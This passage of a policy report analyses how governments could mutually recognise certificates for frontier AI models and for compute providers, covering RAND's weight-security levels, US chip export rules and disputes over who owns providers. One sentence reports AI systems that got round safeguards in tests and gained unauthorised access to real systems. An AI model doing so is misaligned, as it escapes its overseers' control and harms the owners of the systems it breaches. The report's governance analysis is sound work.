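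One solution, suggested by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett in *AI Certification* (2021), is to base certificates on lasting governance criteria and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. An auditor could certify that a developer tests every version, guards its models against theft and reports incidents, and the certificate would remain valid after the next release. But a foreign government would learn less from it about what the newest model can do. Slow evaluation is therefore a much greater obstacle to certifying a single version than to certifying the developer.

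Limited review capacity seems about as large an obstacle for frontier models as it was for earlier schemes. If eight developers each released a frontier model every three months, testers would face 32 models a year, far fewer than the 382 products newly certified under Common Criteria in 2024. But if four governments tested each model separately, they would need 128 evaluations, and few people are skilled at attacking frontier models, a scarcity reflected in the exception in the EU's code.

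### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in March 2027 and CAISI tests it for 30 days. The government then issues a certificate, which it does not do today, stating that the model's hacking ability is below a set level and that its safeguards withstood attack. The developer presents the certificate in the EU, Britain and Japan.

| Point of agreement | EU | Britain | Japan |
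|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fails: EU duties cover more than hacking | Nothing to fail: no law requires a test | Fails in part: government buyers have their own check sheets |
| Test methods | Doubtful: the Commission may not see the settings or questions | Probably holds: the two institutes have tested models together | Doubtful for secret tests, better for public benchmarks |
| Who may test | Possible: CAISI might count as an outside evaluator | Probably holds | Possible |
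| Duty to accept | Fails: the Commission can still test the model and restrict it | Fails: the certificate has no legal effect | Fails: each government buyer decides |

In the EU the certificate fails at the first step because the developer must also assess risks such as biological misuse and loss of control, and show that it protects the model against theft. The American result could still save the developer some work if it named CAISI as its outside evaluator and the AI Office accepted that choice. Accreditation would give the office a firmer basis for its decision. Many countries' accreditation bodies already belong to international recognition arrangements, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, counts membership as a sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders. But nobody yet accredits evaluators of frontier models.

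Britain's institute knows American testers better than any other institute does, so trust is highest there. But the certificate would also be least useful there, because companies can offer the model without it, and Reynolds's position makes that unlikely to change soon.

In Japan the certificate would matter mostly for public buyers. An official filling in a check sheet could use it as evidence about hacking but would need other tests for the rest of the sheet. If the developer released a major update in June, the official would have to check the model again, and CAISI's result would apply to a version the government no longer used.

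### Reasons the pattern might not hold

Only a few companies build frontier models, so regulators would deal with the same engineers repeatedly, as aircraft regulators do. Those companies would also save time if every country accepted the same test. But while aircraft trade runs both ways, most of the trade in frontier models between the United States and its allies runs one way, so American agencies have little need for foreign certificates. OSHA was in a similar position in 1998 and never put the electrical safety annex into operation. American developers have more to gain than American electrical manufacturers had, because they need the European market, and they could press their government to cooperate.

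Automated tests are also easy to repeat. An institute with access to the model can rerun a test in days and check whether the results match, whereas the FDA needed five years to assess Europe's drug inspectorates. Trust could therefore grow much faster. But easy repetition also removes much of the reason to share certificates, because a state with access to the model can rerun the tests itself instead of relying on another state's results. Sharing would save the most on expensive tests, such as weeks of attacks by experts, but those are the hardest to compare.

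Fear of catastrophe might push governments further towards cooperation than trade did. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had got round safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for the United States and China to cooperate on cross-border risks. But fear can also keep governments apart. The White House withheld models from British testers because it feared hacking.

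### Predictions

1. By the end of 2028, none of the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan will have to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. This includes any agreement that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, brokers during the country's coming G20 presidency. A published agreement containing that duty, applied to at least one model, would refute the prediction.
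2. If governments do agree to accept each other's results, the first agreement will cover automated tests of ability with prescribed settings. It would be wrong if the first agreement covered attacks on safeguards or a model's tendency to misbehave.
3. The institutes' network will not publish a common pass mark for any dangerous ability before the end of 2027. A numerical limit endorsed by the network, or jointly by three of its members, would refute this.
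4. The American government will delay a foreign institute's access to at least one more American model before the end of 2027. The prediction fails if Britain's institute reports testing every new frontier model from OpenAI and Anthropic before release until then. If neither side reports on access, nobody will be able to score it.
5. If a government starts certifying individual model versions by the end of 2029 and requires expert attacks as well as automated tests, most certificates in its first year will arrive after the developer has released a newer version. The dates on the public register would settle this.
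6. If the EU drafts a certificate for general-purpose models by the end of 2029, ownership rules will not be the main dispute. A delay of more than a year over such rules would refute this, and would suggest that the cloud dispute depended less on European competitors than it appeared to.
7. If an AI system causes deaths or very costly damage in several countries at once, foreign institutes will have more access to American models a year later than they had before. If they have less, fear of catastrophe is a weaker reason for optimism than the September signatories hoped.

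## Which obstacles would recur in certifying compute providers

Governments have certified cloud data centres for more than a decade, so evaluators know far more about checking a compute provider than about testing a frontier model. But the EU's cloud scheme stalled over who owned the providers, and several of those providers now supply computing power for AI.

### Three different certificates

A certificate for a compute provider could show that the provider protects model weights from theft, knows who is training what, or keeps its service running. Each of these would need its own requirements and evaluators.

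A thief who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without restrictions or monitoring (RAND, 2024). An evaluator could check a compute provider's buildings, staff and computers, but the provider's certificate would cover only part of the protection because the developer also decides who can reach the weights. Smart-card laboratories already handle a similar split between chip and software.

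To know who is training what, a compute provider has to check who its large customers are and notice large training runs. A customer renting 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold for the EU's stricter duties on models, in about 29 days. The provider can work this out from its billing records without seeing the model. But if the customer could split the work between two providers, each would record only half, and a certificate covers one provider at a time.

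Continuity of service is the hardest property to certify, because an evaluator can test backup generators and spare capacity but cannot test whether a government will order the provider's owner to cut customers off.

Protecting model weights can also make it harder for compute providers to know their customers. One of RAND's stronger measures is confidential computing, in which chips process data that the data centre's operator cannot read. The operator would still know how many chips a customer was using, but much less about what the customer was doing with them.

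### RAND's five security levels

The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report are the nearest thing to assurance levels for weight protection. Each is defined by the attackers it should probably stop. The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, commercial security software |
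| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for all work on the weights |

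Each RAND level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels rise with the strength of the attacker, as the EU's assurance levels do, but they do not specify what an evaluator must do to confirm that a provider has reached one. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

The levels also leave out two matters that divide governments. They cover theft but not availability, so a provider could reach SL5 and still cut off its customers. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that a company's weights are much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A foreign customer would therefore still have to consider which government could gain access to the provider's facilities.

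### Turning the top level into requirements

The most detailed attempt to make RAND's levels auditable is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026 by members of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It presents its requirements as additions to the NIST catalogue of controls that FedRAMP uses, so an evaluator could check them one at a time. For example, the weights must stay in an enclave within a single building, and hardware must limit how much data can leave it. Any network link between buildings needs two encryption devices from different suppliers.

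The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Current chips fall short because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

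The draft lets the operator's own chief security officer or site manager approve the facility, so it does not yet provide for certification. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. If they cannot, a certificate at this level would depend on national security clearances, which are difficult to share between states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach this level. That is a sensible way to build such data centres quickly, but it would give other countries little say in the requirements.

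### Security as a condition for American chips

The United States has come closer than anyone to certifying foreign data centres because it can make security a condition of buying American chips. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a programme to approve trusted data centre operators in advance. Suppliers could then ship chips to them without a separate licence for each shipment. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the review could cover an operator's customers and security, and that the host country would have to give assurances.

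The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) made the approval much more like a certificate. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could obtain one approval for data centres in most of the world. Companies from elsewhere needed one for each country, plus an agreement between the two governments. Their allowance in each country would have risen from the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

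The rule required foreign operators to meet the controls associated with FedRAMP High and nine more from the NIST catalogue, although they did not need a FedRAMP authorisation. An independent evaluator had to confirm compliance every year. The evaluator needed FedRAMP's recognition and experience of taking a cloud provider through a High assessment. A French firm with years of SecNumCloud work would not have qualified without FedRAMP's recognition.

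The rule also required operators to restrict a connection to a narrow, well-reviewed interface if an attacker could use it to extract a model's weights in six months or less. For weights that fill two terabytes, the threshold is about 127 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words of text, a second. A popular chatbot sends out more than that, so the requirement would have covered ordinary commercial services.

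Operators that needed approval country by country also had to list their customers, and all approved operators had to account for their chips twice a year. None could train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and the listed allies without permission. Operators had to be free of control or influence from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau could inspect records and buildings, and an operator that broke the rules could lose its approval worldwide.

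None of these security requirements was properly tested. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the main ones, but in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the bureau kept the older controls on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries and promised to replace the rule. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows that the unenforced guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026.

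### What replaced it

The replacement took 18 months, and the administration dropped one draft during that time. According to a Reuters account relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm, the early 2026 draft might have required buyers of up to 100,000 chips to get assurances from their governments, and sites approaching 200,000 chips might have had to admit American inspectors. An industry source dismissed the draft as "diffusion 2.0" in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew it eight days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

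Meanwhile the government made narrower arrangements. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Buyers must screen remote users, and an outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. This is a kind of certification, but it covers the chips rather than the data centre. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that in July the United Arab Emirates left two groups of countries that face tighter export limits, though only approved organisations there can receive AI chips. Abu Dhabi is planning a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres.

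On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the January 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

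Officials can apply much of this rule by checking who owns a company, without measuring how well anyone guards the weights. American policy has therefore moved away from certification and towards checking ownership.

The rule could also disrupt service for customers with no connection to China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian hospital that rents computing power from one of them could suffer if the operator can no longer buy replacement chips.

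### Would ownership block agreement again?

The United States and the EU both want ownership rules, but they distrust different owners. The table compares the American guidelines of January 2025 with the levels in the EU's proposed cloud law, for a provider that meets every technical requirement.

| Provider's owner | American guidelines | EU cloud law as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| American | Eligible | Level 1, perhaps level 2 |
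| French | Eligible without Chinese ties | All levels, if its software is also free of foreign control at level 4 |
| Emirati | Eligible by country, with an agreement between governments | Level 1, perhaps level 2; level 3 if the Commission recognises the Emirates |
| Chinese | Excluded | Probably none |

Washington and Brussels could probably agree to exclude Chinese-owned providers from a shared certificate, but they could not easily agree on American-owned ones. Letting American-owned providers reach the top level would not address Europe's worry about American court orders and sanctions, and excluding them would be unacceptable to the United States. European governments also disagree among themselves, as they did over the cloud scheme.

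How much a provider's ownership matters depends on what the certificate covers. Ownership would probably be decisive for continuity of service, because the owner's government is one of the main risks. European ownership would not entirely remove the risk from foreign governments, since a French operator running on American chips still needs the US government to permit or tolerate its buying more. For protecting model weights, ownership should matter less at the lower security levels, where the attackers are criminals and insiders. At SL4 and SL5 the attackers are states, so any government with legal power over the operator might try to steal the weights.

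Certifying that compute providers know who their customers are would raise a different dispute, over who receives the information. European providers may be willing to check their customers but not to send a list of them to the US government.

### A foreign auditor inside the data centre

Suppose a French data centre has three halls. Ordinary businesses rent the first, an AI developer trains models in the second, and the defence ministry uses the third. An American evaluator arrives to check the site.

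The businesses would probably accept the visit, since commercial auditors already inspect shared data centres. The developer has more to lose, because an auditor could learn valuable research ideas without touching the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that some of these ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Under Thiergart and her colleagues' draft, anyone who enters the protected area unescorted needs the operator's highest clearance. An escorted auditor could check locks and shielding but would struggle to test the systems independently.

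The ministry would almost certainly refuse. The operator could leave that hall out of the evaluation, but the three halls may share guards, power and network staff. A weakness in any of these could affect all three halls, and the auditor might have to describe it in a report that goes to Washington.

To get round this, French evaluators could inspect the site themselves, and American officials could observe their work at a less sensitive one. The FDA learned to trust European drug inspectors in much this way, but watching someone inspect a commercial hall gives only indirect evidence about a military one.

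States might still admit American inspectors in exchange for chips. In a paper, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai object that American review of large foreign projects would make transparency largely one-way, since applicants would have to reveal sensitive commercial information. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in that argument, but a French operator could fairly make it too, because the January 2025 rule gave American officials access to foreign sites without offering other governments similar access in the United States.

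### The other obstacles compared with models

| Obstacle | Frontier models | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership criteria | Weaker than for cloud services | Probably decisive for continuity and for protection against states |
| Non-comparable evaluations | Stronger, because methods change results | Weaker up to SL3, strong above it |
| National security reservation | Could be decisive before release | Strong where governments share the buildings |
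| Displacement of national schemes | Weak for now | Strong for general security, weak for an added layer |
| Slow evaluation | Strong for a single version | Moderate |
| Review capacity | About as limiting as in earlier schemes | Severe at the highest levels |

Evaluators from different countries should reach similar conclusions about guards, locks and login systems, but they would have more trouble above SL3. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what weaker attackers can do than about state operations, and many of the best-informed people cannot share what they know. A certificate at SL5 would also be hard to prove wrong, because states conceal their successful thefts.

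A scheme that replaced FedRAMP, SecNumCloud and Germany's C5 would meet the same resistance as the EU's cloud scheme. A weight-protection certificate could avoid that resistance by adding requirements to whichever certificate a provider already holds. The January 2025 rule took this approach with FedRAMP's High controls, but it did not accept European equivalents.

Buildings change slowly, so a certificate for a site would stay current longer than one for a model. The chips and software inside change faster, and a growing cluster may be quite different after a year, but annual checks could deal with much of this change.

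If ten operators each had 20 large sites, and a team of six needed a month at each, annual checks would require about 17 teams, or 100 specialists. It would be easy to find that many people to check SL2, but much harder to find 100 who can think like a state intelligence service and whom several governments trust.

### Predictions

1. By the end of 2029, the United States and the EU will have no agreement to accept each other's certificates for their most sensitive cloud or AI data centres. A published agreement covering FedRAMP's Class D or the EU's "high" level would refute this.
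2. If the EU drafts a certificate that promises continuity of service by the end of 2029, the treatment of American owners will be the main dispute and will delay adoption by more than a year. Adoption within two years of the first draft would refute this.
3. The first weight-protection certificate that two governments both accept will aim no higher than criminals and insiders, or SL3. It would be wrong if that certificate required evaluators to test against state attackers.
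4. If the United States again makes an outside security audit a condition of exporting chips before 2030, it will require NIST controls and evaluators that an American body has recognised. Accepting a European certificate instead would refute this.
5. If the EU's cloud law passes with level 2 as proposed, at least one national authority will formally object to another's approval of an American-owned provider within two years of the first application. If several such providers win approval without an objection, the ownership dispute is milder than it looks.
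6. No government will publicly agree before the end of 2030 to let another government's inspectors certify a data centre hall that processes its classified information.

American control over the supply of advanced chips is the best reason to doubt these predictions. A country that needs chips may accept American requirements, evaluators and inspectors without a mutual recognition agreement. If twenty countries did this, operators in all of them would in effect hold the same certificate, and Europe's ownership dispute would affect only part of the market. The Emirates' willingness to limit chips to approved organisations suggests such bargains are possible.

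Washington has so far been reluctant to use this power. It retreated from the January 2025 rule after protests from industry and allied governments, and it withdrew the 2026 draft before consulting the public. Congress may push for stricter conditions, and a serious theft of model weights would strengthen the case for them. Even then, American officials would have to persuade allies to open their data centres to inspectors while the United States kept its own closed to allied inspectors.
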